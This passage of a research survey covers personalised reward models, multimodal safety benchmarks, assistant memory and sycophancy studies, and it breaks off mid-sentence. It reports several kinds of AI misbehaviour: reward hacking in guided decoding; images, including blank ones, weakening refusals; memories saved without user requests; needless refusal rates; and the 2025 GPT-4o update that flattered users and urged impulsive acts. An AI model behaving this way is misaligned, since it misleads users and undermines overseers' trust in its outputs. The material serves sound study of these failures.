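The judges in the first three rows received no information about the user, so their scores show how often the personal answer also looks better to a stranger, not how well the judges can personalise. Some advice, such as talking to one's supervisor, is good for almost anyone. The last row shows that the task becomes easy once the judge knows what the user wants.

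Gemini 3 Flash may also have had an advantage because it wrote the answers. A simple classifier trained on similar pairs could also pick the right answer 61–65% of the time from style alone, using only how often each answer contained words like "the" and "of". But six reward models scored about the same before and after another language model reworded every answer, so they were probably not relying on exact phrasing.

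### Why better predictions may not produce better answers

A reward model that predicts choices still has to help a language model write. Training a separate policy for every user would be very expensive, so Rezk and colleagues used reward-guided decoding, which leaves the policy unchanged. At each step, the program takes the policy's most likely next tokens and picks the token $v$ with the highest

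$$\log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) + \lambda\, r(v \mid x, y_{<t}, u)$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text so far and $\lambda$ sets the influence of the personal reward. The reward model learned from finished answers but now has to score half-written sentences. On TL;DR, ranking the methods by how well their reward models predicted choices gave nearly a different order from ranking them by how well the guided policies did. The two rankings agreed on roughly 54–66% of pairs of methods, where chance would give 50%.

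That test still used recorded answers. To test newly generated ones, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP, in which a model writes a title for a researcher's abstract and a program counts the words this title shares with the researcher's own. The table shows results for a policy with 7 billion parameters.

| Method | Reward model's accuracy at predicting choices | Word overlap with the real title (0–100) |
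|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | – | 45.5 |
| Generic reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| LoRe, trained in alternating steps | 85.0% | 41.1 |
| Random examples from the user in the prompt | – | 47.4 |
| Relevant examples from the user in the prompt | – | 48.9 |

Two reward models led to equally good titles even though their accuracy differed by almost 20 points. One of the two most accurate reward models made the titles worse on average, though its results varied widely between runs. Putting the user's examples in the prompt worked better than any reward model. The rejected title in each pair belonged to another paper on a similar subject, so a reward model could often choose correctly by matching the title to the abstract. An accuracy of 85% on this test is therefore weak evidence that the model had learned the author's taste.

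Using the same reward model to guide answers and evaluate them hides the problem, which is again reward hacking. The generic reward model scored its guided titles above unguided ones 99.9% of the time, although the guided titles were only half a point closer to the real titles.

*Personalized RewardBench* contains a similar warning. Six reward models each picked the best of 16 answers from a small language model. The reward model with the lowest benchmark accuracy, which did worse than chance on arts questions, made the second-best picks. Across all six, the rank correlation between accuracy and the quality of the picks was 0.26. Ma and colleagues stress that the correlation was lower for earlier personal benchmarks, at 0.09, but with six models even a correlation of 0.8 would not be statistically significant. When they used the reward models for reinforcement learning with no drift penalty,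 two of the six trained policies were worse on average than the original.

A reward model's errors also matter more when there are more answers to choose from. Suppose the model greatly overrates one answer in 50. Only about 4% of pairs will contain an overrated answer, but about 73% of pools of 64 answers will, and in those pools an overrated answer will probably get the highest score.

Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, measured how much is lost through such poor selection. A language model with 7 billion parameters wrote 64 candidates for each request in nine datasets, including headlines, tweets and long answers. The researchers compared the candidates with what the user had written. The closest candidate got closer to the user's text as more were added, but generic reward models mostly failed to find it, even with the user's profile in the prompt. The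 best of the four reward models captured at most 23% of the possible gain, and less than 12% on eight of the nine datasets.

Their remedy is a small network that uses the language model's internal vectors for the request, the profile and a candidate to predict how closely the candidate will match the user's text. It learns from 64 scored candidates per request, so its training resembles the later task of choosing among candidates. With about 3 million parameters, it beat the generic reward models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on every dataset. Fine-tuning one of those large models on the same candidates worked better still.

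The possible gain is probably an overestimate, because the ideal selector has access to the user's own text. Among 64 candidates, some will share more words with that text by chance, and the user might have liked another just as much. Two measures of word overlap agreed on the best candidate in only 12–37% of pools. The study shows that systems can select much better, but it had no human judges, so it can't show how much of the improvement users would notice.

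### Simulated and real researchers

Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, compared simulated and real users of the same system. They built MyScholarQA, a personalised "deep research" tool, which searches for scientific papers and writes a long report with citations. It works in three steps:

1. The user picks some papers, and a language model infers a profile of the user's knowledge, research and writing styles, audience and opinions.
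2. When the user asks a question, the system suggests actions, such as adding a section on metrics. Some draw on the profile and others are generic.
3. The system writes a report that follows the actions the user has approved, and highlights where it did so.

In the first test, each simulated user was a set of papers by one computer scientist. The researchers matched these sets with 100 questions and had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge the results. About 97% of the profile statements agreed with the papers they cited. The judge preferred personalised actions to generic ones 91–95% of the time, depending on which model wrote them. The reports scored higher than those from every rival system, including two commercial ones, on three of five measures. However, personalised actions contradicted the question 16–28% of the time, compared with 7–11% for generic ones.

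Balepur and colleagues looked at 31 papers on personalisation from ACL 2025, a major language-technology conference, and found that only two included studies with real end users.

They then interviewed 21 computer-science researchers for 90 minutes each. Each participant brought five papers and three questions of their own, and thought aloud while editing their profile, choosing actions and rating the reports. Participants were satisfied with 73% of what they judged, and several were surprised by how much the system had inferred about them. The table shows the nine most common faults in the rest.

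| Output | Fault | Share of complaints about that output |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Terms or details that don't fit the user's field | 27.6% |
| Profile | Something true of a few papers stated as true of the person | 17.9% |
| Profile | A habit of the whole field presented as personal | 12.8% |
| Profile | A false contrast between what the user is and isn't | 12.2% |
| Action | Too narrow | 43.8% |
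| Action | Too far from the question | 23.6% |
| Report | Too vague | 38.0% |
| Report | Wrong style or format | 25.3% |
| Report | Part of the action ignored | 22.8% |

The automatic measures had missed all nine. For example, the system told one user that they list their contributions in their papers. Such a statement can be accurate and correctly cited, and so pass a check against the papers, but it is useless because nearly everyone in the field does the same. Some complaints would be almost impossible to predict from the output alone, such as when participants rejected actions because they didn't trust the system to carry them out.

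Balepur and colleagues also checked whether better instructions would have let AI judges find these faults. They gave four models the material the participant had seen, along with a definition of the fault and six examples, and asked whether the participant had been satisfied. Each test set contained two liked outputs for every disliked one, and no model did significantly better than the two-thirds accuracy it would have got by always answering "satisfied".

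### What each kind of user can show

In *Personalized RewardBench*, by contrast, an AI judge agreed with human raters on 97.5% of pairs. That judge and the human raters worked from the same list of what the user wanted, whereas the judges in the deep-research study had to infer what a participant wanted from papers and a question. AI judges can evidently check an answer against criteria they are given, but they are much worse at working out what a user's criteria are.

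Simulated users have the same limitation, because a developer or a language model wrote their criteria. The synthetic preferences in P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM are also perfectly consistent, which makes them easier to learn than a real person's. Dong and colleagues argue that imperfect simulations can still help researchers develop methods. This is reasonable, because a method that can't learn the opposite tastes of perfectly consistent users will probably fail with real ones. Success with simulated users is much weaker evidence that a method will work with real ones, since methods that did well on simulated users have beaten a generic model only narrowly, if at all, on PRISM.

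Studies with real people have their own gaps. All 21 participants were computer scientists using one tool, and they judged its reports immediately rather than after using them in their work. There was also no generic system to compare the 73% with. In an earlier trial, five people all preferred the personalised reports to generic ones, but they had also chosen the actions, so the benefit may have come from having more control. They liked generic and personalised actions about equally, at around 60%, although the AI judge had overwhelmingly favoured the personalised ones. FSPO's human study included a comparison, but not with answers made for other users, so it couldn't isolate the effect of personal fit as ViPer's could.

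### Enough history, and the relevant parts of it

Even when users disagree strongly, a system needs enough evidence about each of them. In Dong and colleagues' tests on PersonalLLM, a method trained to adapt to new users from examples performed almost as well with 30 to 300 choices as separate reward models trained on 100,000. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user was barely better than using the generic one.

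Longer histories also helped in some of Ma, Zhang and Zhao's tests. The overlap between generated tweets and users' real ones rose from 0.41 for people with fewer than ten past items to 0.45 for those with 50 to 99. Paper titles improved too, but long answers showed no clear trend, and headlines got worse for users with more than 100 items. The gains may instead have occurred because people with long histories write more predictably. For tweets and titles, the system put only three past items in the prompt, so a longer history mainly gave it more to choose from.

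In the Pref-LaMP results, relevant examples improved the titles by 3.4 points over no personalisation, while random examples improved them by 2.0. But the language model must be able to use the examples. With a policy of 0.5 billion parameters, even relevant ones made the overlap slightly worse. This may explain why two studies disagree about the effect of model size. *PersRM-R1* (2025), which supplied examples from each user, found that larger models judged personal fit more accurately. Ma and colleagues found no such pattern in *Personalized RewardBench*, but their main test gave the models no information about the user.

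General-purpose reward models became less accurate when Ma and colleagues added ten of the user's past questions to the prompt. Past questions don't state what the user wants now, and these models had never learned to infer it. The team therefore trained a separate model to turn the history into a short list of points the user would probably want covered. With this list, the reward models recovered the lost accuracy and often did better than with no profile.

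MyScholarQA's personalised actions often conflicted with the question when the user's papers had little to do with it, for example when someone was starting to read about a new field. Balepur and colleagues included generic actions partly for this reason, and one participant asked for a switch to control when the system suggested actions.

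## Safety tests: does good conduct learned in text carry over to images and sound?

Preferences differ between users, but limits on serious harm should apply to everyone. Many multimodal models learned those limits mainly from text. They often still respect the limits when a request states the harm in words, but do so far less often when the words are harmless and the danger is in the picture.

### Why an image can weaken a refusal

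A language model's tendency to refuse depends partly on where its internal state lies along a particular direction. Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, estimate this direction by subtracting the model's average state for harmless requests from its average state for harmful ones:

$$v = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

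Adding $v$ to the state during an ordinary request makes the model more likely to refuse it. Adding an image can have the opposite effect, because the encoder supplies many vectors unlike any in the language model's text safety training, and these can push the state away from refusal. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that correcting this shift during inference reduced LLaVA-7B's rate of unsafe answers to requests with images from 61.5% to as little as 3.2%. The correction required no retraining, so the model must have kept its safety training in some form.

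Even a blank image can lead a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse, according to *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025). Models whose representations of images and text lie further apart tend to be less safe. This gap appears during pre-training on images and text, and later fine-tuning doesn't remove it.

Most newer models lose much less. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 472 harmful aims, varying both the request and the image. The table shows how often five of the models refused.

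| Model | Harmful request, no image | Harmful request, harmful picture | Neutral request, harmful picture | Neutral request, harm written in the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 76.9% | 62.1% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 98.1% | 89.2% | 95.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 91.5% | 57.8% | 89.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 99.5% | 89.1% | 99.5% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 67.8% | 10.4% | 61.7% |

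When a harmful picture accompanied a harmful request, eight of the ten models refused about as often as before or more often. All ten models refused the neutral request, which only asked for the steps of the activity shown, more often when the picture contained harmful text than when it showed a harmful scene. This suggests that they detect harm largely by reading. Li and colleagues also found a small set of neurons that were active during refusals of harmful text, and removing them made refusals much rarer. They found no comparable set for images.

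### A harmless question beside the wrong picture

Suppose someone sends a photograph of where they are standing and asks how to practise running there. Advice about pace and posture is a good answer if the photograph shows a footpath, but it could get them killed if the photograph shows the edge of a cliff. The model has to recognise the edge, connect it with the risk of falling, and change its answer.

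Xiao and colleagues examined 200 cases in which Qwen3-VL-8B failed at this kind of task. In 37%, the answer gave no sign that the model had detected the danger. In the other 63%, the model responded to the relevant part of the request but did not identify the risk. For example, it helped promote a plan to eat 1,000 burgers in 24 hours. Better perception would therefore not fix most of these failures.

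The same model responded safely 98.3% of the time when the text expressed the harm, but only 53.3% of the time when the danger depended on the picture. Its attention patterns may explain this gap. In the layers most involved in refusal, harmful words received 16.2% of the attention the model gave to text, while harmful parts of a picture received 3.0% of the attention it gave to the image. These shares are hard to compare, because a small hazard may occupy only a few of an image's many patches. A paired test that kept the picture and the underlying aim the same provides stronger evidence. Stating the harm in words moved the model's state much further towards refusal than a harmless wording did, but hardly changed its position on a measure of meaning.

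### Tests of ordinary use

*Multimodal Situational Safety* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the running example to introduce MSSBench, a benchmark of 1,960 pairs, each made up of a request and a picture. The request is safe in half of the pictured situations and unsafe in the other half. In 1,200 pairs the request is a user's question, and in the other 760 it is an instruction to a household robot, such as to turn on a microwave that has a knife inside.

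The best model in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, responded correctly in 94.8% of the safe conversations but only 43.5% of the unsafe ones. GPT-4o scored 98.8% and 19.8%. In unsafe household situations, their scores fell to 13.4% and 3.9%. A model that always complied would score 50% overall, so an average greatly understates the problem. When Zhou and colleagues asked the models outright whether a request was safe, the models caught more dangers but also raised more false alarms.

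In a further experiment on household tasks, the models had more trouble knowing what to look for in a picture than seeing it. One copy of the model decided which detail to check, and another judged whether the instruction was safe. Claude judged correctly 62.1% of the time. Telling it which detail to check raised this to 76.3%, and also telling it what the picture showed raised it to 83.6%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 69.0%, 82.2% and 87.1%.

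*Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) introduced SIUO, a benchmark of fewer than 170 questions in which neither the text nor the image is unsafe alone. In one example, a user asks how to invite a friend to play a piano duet with both hands, and the picture suggests the friend may not be able to use both. Many newer models still score poorly on SIUO. The table shows the share of safe responses Xiao and colleagues measured before and after applying a correction they devised.

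| Model | Original | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.3% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 45.5% | 75.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 31.1% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 40.1% | 79.9% |

The larger Qwen model was no safer than the smaller one, so scale alone doesn't solve the problem. To correct it, the researchers take the difference between the model's internal states when it refuses harmful text and when it answers risky combinations. They add this difference at a layer where it makes the model refuse risky combinations much more often than ordinary questions. They then adjust the added direction so that it changes ordinary answers as little as possible. The model's parameters stay the same.

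With the correction, Qwen3-VL-8B gave answers that were both safe and helpful 70% of the time, up from 38%, so it wasn't just refusing more. Its scores on three general tests barely changed, but the ordinary questions used to tune the correction came from one of those tests, MM-Vet. None of the three focuses on harmless requests that look dangerous, where needless refusals are most likely.

### Training on safety preferences

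Developers can also teach safe behaviour with preference data about images. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (*SPA-VL*, 2024) automatically built a dataset of 100,788 examples. They searched for pictures related to 53 kinds of harm and had Gemini write three questions or statements about each picture. Twelve models answered these prompts, and GPT-4V compared two answers to each prompt for harmlessness and helpfulness. It judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time.

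DPO training on this dataset reduced unsafe answers from the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 from 44% to zero on 265 test questions. GPT-4 also rated LLaVA's answers to ordinary requests as more helpful when LLaVA had trained on more of the data. Training the projection layer along with the language model reduced unsafe answers on MM-SafetyBench from 1.6% to 0.6%, but made almost no difference on text-only tests. The reduction on MM-SafetyBench is small, but it fits the idea that part of the problem is how LLaVA converts images for its language model.

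A preferred answer is only the better of two, so it can still be unsafe. An automatic classifier flagged 11.7% of SPA-VL's preferred answers as unsafe. A single label also combines safety and usefulness, which can conflict because a bare refusal may be the safest answer but the least useful.

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, therefore collected separate judgements of helpfulness and safety. From these they trained a reward model $R$, which scores helpfulness, and a cost model $C$, which gives harmful answers positive scores and safe ones negative scores. With $x$ standing for the image and the prompt, the aim is

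$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi_\theta}\, R(x,y) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad C(x,y) \leq 0$$

The policy $\pi_\theta$ should be as helpful as possible without crossing the limit on harm. In training, the method solves

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\lambda \geq 0}\; \big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\big]$$

where $J_R$ and $J_C$ are the average reward and cost, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for harm. The penalty rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. Ji and colleagues also put a ceiling on $\lambda$, because training could collapse without one.

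The first formula limits the cost of every answer, but the second limits only the average. If nine answers have a cost of −1 and a tenth has a cost of 5, the average is −0.4, which meets the second limit even though one answer is very harmful.

GPT-4o compared the trained models with the originals on five test sets. Across three models, the average win rate was 68% for safety and 72% for helpfulness, where 50% would mean no change. LLaVA-1.5 won 96% of safety comparisons on the researchers' own test set when it was trained with reinforcement learning for safety alone, but only 58% when it was trained with Safe RLHF-V. This gap is partly by design, because Safe RLHF-V stops rewarding extra caution once the average harm score is within a set limit. Win rates also don't show how many of the trained models' answers are still dangerous.

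### The cost in needless refusals

Ji and colleagues also trained a filter to check requests and answers for harm. The simpler version wrongly flagged 47% of the safe examples in their test, a rate they describe as low. Training it to distinguish minor, moderate and severe harm reduced the rate to 20%. Llama Guard 3 Vision, an existing filter, wrongly flagged 71%.

Models can become overcautious too. In *ContraSafe-VL*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2-VL-7B on different amounts of safety data. With 1,000 examples, 87.9% of its answers to harmful requests were safe, and it refused 4.1% of harmless requests that contained sensitive pictures. With 20,000 examples, these figures rose to 95.9% and 8.9%. With the full set of about 53,000, they were 96.9% and 6.3%, so more training data doesn't always mean more needless refusals.

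Their dataset includes 10,115 pairs in which the same question is safe with one picture and unsafe with the other. They adapted the image loss from mDPO, replacing the damaged copy of the picture with an edited one that calls for a different response. A refusal that suits the original picture should become less likely with the edited one. This balanced safety and avoiding needless refusals better than cropping the images at random.

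Safety training can also reduce other abilities. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on MathVision, a test of visual mathematics, fell from 55% to 50% after an initial round of fine-tuning on safe answers. Further training on SPA-VL's preferences lowered it to 47%, while training on ContraSafe-VL's preferences brought it back up to 54%.

### What a pass rate leaves unknown

Wu and colleagues rated the original Qwen3-VL-8B safe on 98.2% of SIUO, while Xiao and colleagues rated it safe on 53.3%. On VLSBench, another test of risky combinations, the figures were 95.3% and 65.9%. The two groups used different judges. Under the official instructions for *VLSBench* (2024), a refusal or a suitable warning is acceptable, but an answer that misses the risk and simply does what the user asked is unsafe. Wu and colleagues had a safety model decide whether each answer was harmless. Such a judge might approve sound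 running advice that never mentions the cliff, which could explain much of the difference. Their judge had also voted on the safety labels in their training data, so some of the gain from training may be a closer fit to that judge.

A model may also pass a safety test without using the picture, because the words already reveal the danger. Wu and colleagues had an AI judge rate requests for safety from 1 to 5, where 3 or below meant unsafe. SPA-VL's requests averaged 2.8 without their pictures and 3.0 with them. Ji and colleagues argued that pictures matter more in their dataset, where adding them raised Qwen2-VL-7B's rate of unsafe answers from 3.6% to 27.6%. But pictures can raise that rate by weakening refusals, without making the request more dangerous. Wu and colleagues' judge rated the requests in that dataset slightly safer with their pictures than without.

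A model that gives no unsafe answers to 265 test questions could still give them about 1% of the time, even if the questions perfectly represent what users ask. SPA-VL's test questions came from the same process as its training data, so the rate on unfamiliar requests could be higher. People trying to defeat the safeguards may also get unsafe answers where ordinary requests do not.

Dangerous situations make up a far larger share of most benchmarks than of everyday use. Suppose one photograph in 1,000 shows a hidden danger, and a model catches 95% of these dangers but refuses 1% of harmless requests. It will refuse more than ten harmless requests for every danger it catches. A useful answer with a short warning would usually be better than a refusal, but many pass rates count the two equally.

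### Voice

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that safety training carried over well to speech in GPT-4o, a model that takes in and produces speech directly. About 95% of its answers to written requests were safe, compared with 93% for spoken ones. OpenAI made many of the spoken tests by converting text into synthetic speech, so they mainly show that the model applied its training to the same words when they were spoken. Testers saw some signs that background noise, echoes and interruptions weakened its safeguards.

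Speech also creates risks that text doesn't have. In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o unexpectedly began to imitate the user's voice. The table shows how OpenAI dealt with this and three related risks.

| Risk | Response | Result in OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating a speaker | Preset voices only, with a classifier to stop others | The classifier caught every meaningful departure |
| Identifying a person by voice | Training to refuse | Correct refusals rose from 83% to 98% |
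| Guessing personal traits | Refusing to guess traits such as religion, and hedging about accents | Correct responses rose from 60% to 84% |
| Serving some accents worse | Training on varied voices | Slightly lower accuracy than with the preset voices, but not significantly |

The accent test used 27 English voice samples, so it provides little evidence about other languages. Converted text also cannot test the spoken equivalent of the cliff photograph. For example, "How do I stop this beeping?" is a harmless question unless the sound is a carbon monoxide alarm, in which case a model that attends only to the words might explain how to remove the battery.

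Training data for such cases still seems scarce. NVIDIA lists 30.5 million examples for the first stage that trained Nemotron 3 Nano Omni on all its input types together. About 14,000 of these are text safety examples and about 9,000 are image safety examples, but NVIDIA lists no separate category for audio safety. A later stage added 45,000 safety examples, which NVIDIA does not break down by input type.

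OpenAI also warned that a humanlike voice could encourage users to rely emotionally on a model. Some early testers spoke to GPT-4o as if they had formed a bond with it, saying things like "This is our last day together." Tests of single answers can't measure this risk, because every reply may be acceptable while the attachment grows over weeks of conversation.

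## Trials and deployed assistants: what happens when a model adapts to its user

Hundreds of millions of people already use assistants that can adapt to them, mainly through memory, which carries information from one conversation to the next. Records from these products show how assistants fail in real use and what they store about users, but seldom show what would have happened without personalisation. Controlled experiments can make that comparison, though most cover a single conversation.

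### How an assistant's memory works

Most of the experimental methods learn a reward for each user or train a model to interpret a user's choices. Product memory is simpler. Everyone uses the same model, and the product keeps a separate store of information about each person:

1. A user mentions something, such as being vegetarian.
2. The system writes a note about it, either during the conversation or later in the background.
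3. When the user asks a new question, the system looks for stored information that seems relevant.
4. The model receives that information along with the question.

In the notation $r(x, y, u)$, the notes are a form of $u$. Correcting a note can change the next answer without changing the model's parameters. But most notes record facts, plans and stated wishes instead of choices between answers. For example, a note that someone has two cats doesn't help determine how long the model's answers should be.

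OpenAI's *Dreaming*, published in June 2026, describes how ChatGPT's memory developed. The first version, from April 2024, saved a list of memories during conversations. These went out of date, so ChatGPT might keep recommending restaurants in Singapore after the user had flown home. In April 2025 OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that draws on many past chats to build a picture of the user. The 2026 version relies mainly on this process, which also revises old information, for example by changing a planned trip into a past one.

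OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT recalls facts about the user, follows the user's preferences and accounts for the passage of time. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, the scores rose between 2025 and 2026 from 67.9% to 82.8% for recall, from 55.3% to 71.3% for preferences and from 52.2% to 75.1% for time. The newest system still fails to follow a known preference in more than a quarter of test cases. The tests also do not measure whether memory makes the advice better or merely more agreeable.

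Anthropic has moved in nearly the opposite direction. Claude used to summarise a user's conversations every 24 hours. For most users, it now saves separate topics during the chat, as Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains. Users on paid plans can also ask Claude to search their old conversations, and the chat shows each search.

Google's *Personal Intelligence* describes a system in Gemini that checks whether past chats, the user's instructions or data from Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube would help with a question. Users choose which apps to connect, but the setting for learning from past chats was on by default when Google introduced it in Canada. To connect Google Photos, users had to turn on face grouping and select their own face, according to Google's help instructions for the early US release. Gemini can therefore combine what users type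 with what their photos show about them and their families.

### What users can see, correct and delete

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users can read | A high-level summary, and sources for some answers | A summary generated on request | Every saved topic |
| How to correct it | Edit the summary or tell ChatGPT | Edit the summary or type an instruction | Edit the topic or tell Claude |
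| Effect of deleting a chat | A memory saved separately remains | Information in a connected app remains | Memories saved from it remain |
| Sensitive topics | May appear if the user mentions them | May appear | Not saved by default |

ChatGPT's summary leaves out some of what the system can use, and the sources listed below an answer may not include everything that influenced it. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that the option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to a fact less often but doesn't delete it. To remove the fact, a user has to delete the saved memory, the chat where it came up, and any copies in files or connected apps.

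Google began offering Gemini's Memory summary in November 2026. It is officially for adults in the United States with a paid plan, but *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that it also worked on a free account outside the country. In *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, Ellis (2026) tried removing the fact that she had two cats. Gemini could then no longer tell her how many cats she had, but it could tell her that she had changed something about cats in her memory summary.

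Claude has the strictest default for sensitive subjects. It doesn't save topics such as health, religion or politics unless the user turns on a setting, and then it shows a notice each time it saves one. It never saves immigration status, criminal history or financial account numbers, even on request, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. The redesign made deletion harder in one respect. Deleting a chat used to remove its contents from the summary, but topics saved from a chat now stay until the user deletes them separately.

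### What ChatGPT saved about 80 people

Few people know what their assistant has stored about them. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected ChatGPT histories from 80 paid volunteers, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had used their legal right to a copy of their data. The histories of 65 volunteers contained a total of 2,050 memories.

Only 84 of the memories, or 4%, followed a message with a phrase such as "remember" or "add to memory". ChatGPT created the other 96% without any request that the researchers could detect. This fits poorly with OpenAI's later statement that saved memories rely on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember something. The search could have missed requests worded differently, such as "from now on, call me Sam", but it would have to have missed a great many to change the conclusion.

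A larger study, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026), found nearly the same share. It examined histories from 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found no explicit request for more than 95% of the memories. It searched for requests in several languages and allowed for spelling mistakes. Both studies cover memories that ChatGPT saved one at a time. The share matters less for the newer system, dreaming, which works in the background without waiting for requests.

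Dash and colleagues also had GPT-4o look for psychological information, which it found in 52% of the memories. Some of these were intimate, such as a note that a user felt lonely despite having friends and family. But 73% of the psychological memories included a "desire", which covers any preference, wish or goal, so a note that someone prefers window seats would count. Much of what the study calls psychological is therefore information an assistant needs to adapt to someone.

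The privacy findings are more worrying. About 7% of the memories contained information that European law treats as especially sensitive, and 35% of participants had health information in memory. OpenAI's policy was not to save sensitive details unless the user asked. Users can't have asked for all of these memories, because only 4% of all memories followed a request.

The accuracy of the memories is harder to judge. The paper reports that 84% were directly grounded in what users had said, but its method section defines this measure as the fraction of a memory's words that also appear in the user's history, so a false memory could score well by using common words. In a more informative test, GPT-4o judged that 77% of memories stated or paraphrased something from the conversations, 14% followed logically, 5% had weak support and 4% had none. The last two groups come to about 185 memories, or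 nearly three for each person who had any. Some of these may have been correct, because GPT-4o couldn't see the files that users had uploaded.

When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT saved the note "User likes Nirvana." The guess was reasonable, but the user might have been choosing music for a friend's party. Such guesses can do more harm in medicine. Zaman and Hoque found that memory tended to record passing symptoms as lasting diagnoses, which could then affect unrelated answers months later.

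Dash and colleagues built a tool that rewrites questions before the chatbot receives them. For example, it changes "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" to "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" More than 94% of the rewritten questions no longer linked the sensitive information to the user. This works well when the answer doesn't depend on who is asking. But someone who takes medication that interacts with cannabis would get safer advice by mentioning the medication.

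### Agreeing with users and mirroring their views

Stored information can also make an assistant more sycophantic. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) distinguish two forms of sycophancy in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. Agreement sycophancy protects the user's self-image, as when a model tells someone who shouted at a flatmate that they did nothing wrong. Perspective sycophancy mirrors the user's outlook. When asked for a policy to reduce rents, a model might suggest rent control to a left-wing user and looser building rules to a right-wing one, without agreeing with anything either had said.

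The researchers had 38 students at US colleges use a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks instead of their usual assistants. Each student asked 90 questions on average. The researchers then tested five models on accounts of ten personal conflicts, adapted from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each account ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the person had done anything wrong.

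Each model answered with no context, with a student's actual conversations, and with a memory profile that a language model had summarized from those conversations. The table shows how often the answers were sycophantic without context and how much each kind of context added to that rate.

| Model | No context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
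| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The paper reports the changes as percentages, but they are percentage points, because they are coefficients from a regression on a yes-or-no outcome. Gemini's rate therefore rose from 30% to roughly 75%. Strictly, this coefficient describes only the eight students who were neither men nor liberals. The differences for other students were not statistically significant, but with so few people the study could have missed some.

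A short profile had more effect than the conversations it came from, likely in part because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer and the conversations didn't. That instruction may have led some models to take the user's side. Giving the models the instruction without a profile would test this. Adding unrelated conversations, with nothing about the student in them, also raised sycophancy, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini, so the effect doesn't require personal information.

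In every conflict the person asking was in the wrong, so a model that blamed everybody would have got a perfect score, and the study can't show how well the models distinguish good behaviour from bad. The judge, GPT-4o, agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time, which is enough to detect a change of 45 points but not one of 2. The researchers built the memory profiles themselves because the companies don't make their memory systems available for this kind of test. The results therefore show that memory can make a model much more agreeable, but not that Gemini's actual memory does so. GPT-5.1's results suggest that the problem is avoidable.

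To measure perspective sycophancy, the students rated pairs of answers about US policy, one written with their conversations as context and one without. They scored how close each answer was to their own views on a scale from 1 to 4. Context made no significant difference on average, but it did when the model could work out a student's politics. Claude Sonnet 4's answers were about 0.4 points closer to a student's views when it described those views very accurately than when it made no guess. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the difference was 0.24 points.

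The models in this study became more agreeable whether or not they understood the user, but they needed to understand the user to mirror their views, so agreement and mirroring have different causes. Mirroring is also harder to call a fault, because a personal reward model would score an answer higher if it were closer to the user's outlook. What Jain and colleagues count as sycophancy could therefore count as success in personal alignment, depending on the task. A user who wants help writing a speech for their party needs the model to write from their outlook, while one who is deciding how to vote also needs to hear other views.

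### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the 38-user study, the models became more agreeable without any new training. Training on users' approval can also make a model more agreeable, and it affects all users at once. Over 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

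OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, gives the fullest explanation. The update combined several changes to how the model used feedback, memory and newer data, including an added reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

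In an invented example, the main signal scores a candid answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score them at 0.6 and 0.9. The candid answer scores higher overall, 0.76 to 0.66, if user ratings make up 20% of the total reward, but the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.70, if they make up 50%. The two answers tie at 40%. Near that point, a small change in the weights can reverse which answer training rewards more, even though neither signal has changed.

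OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem for several reasons:

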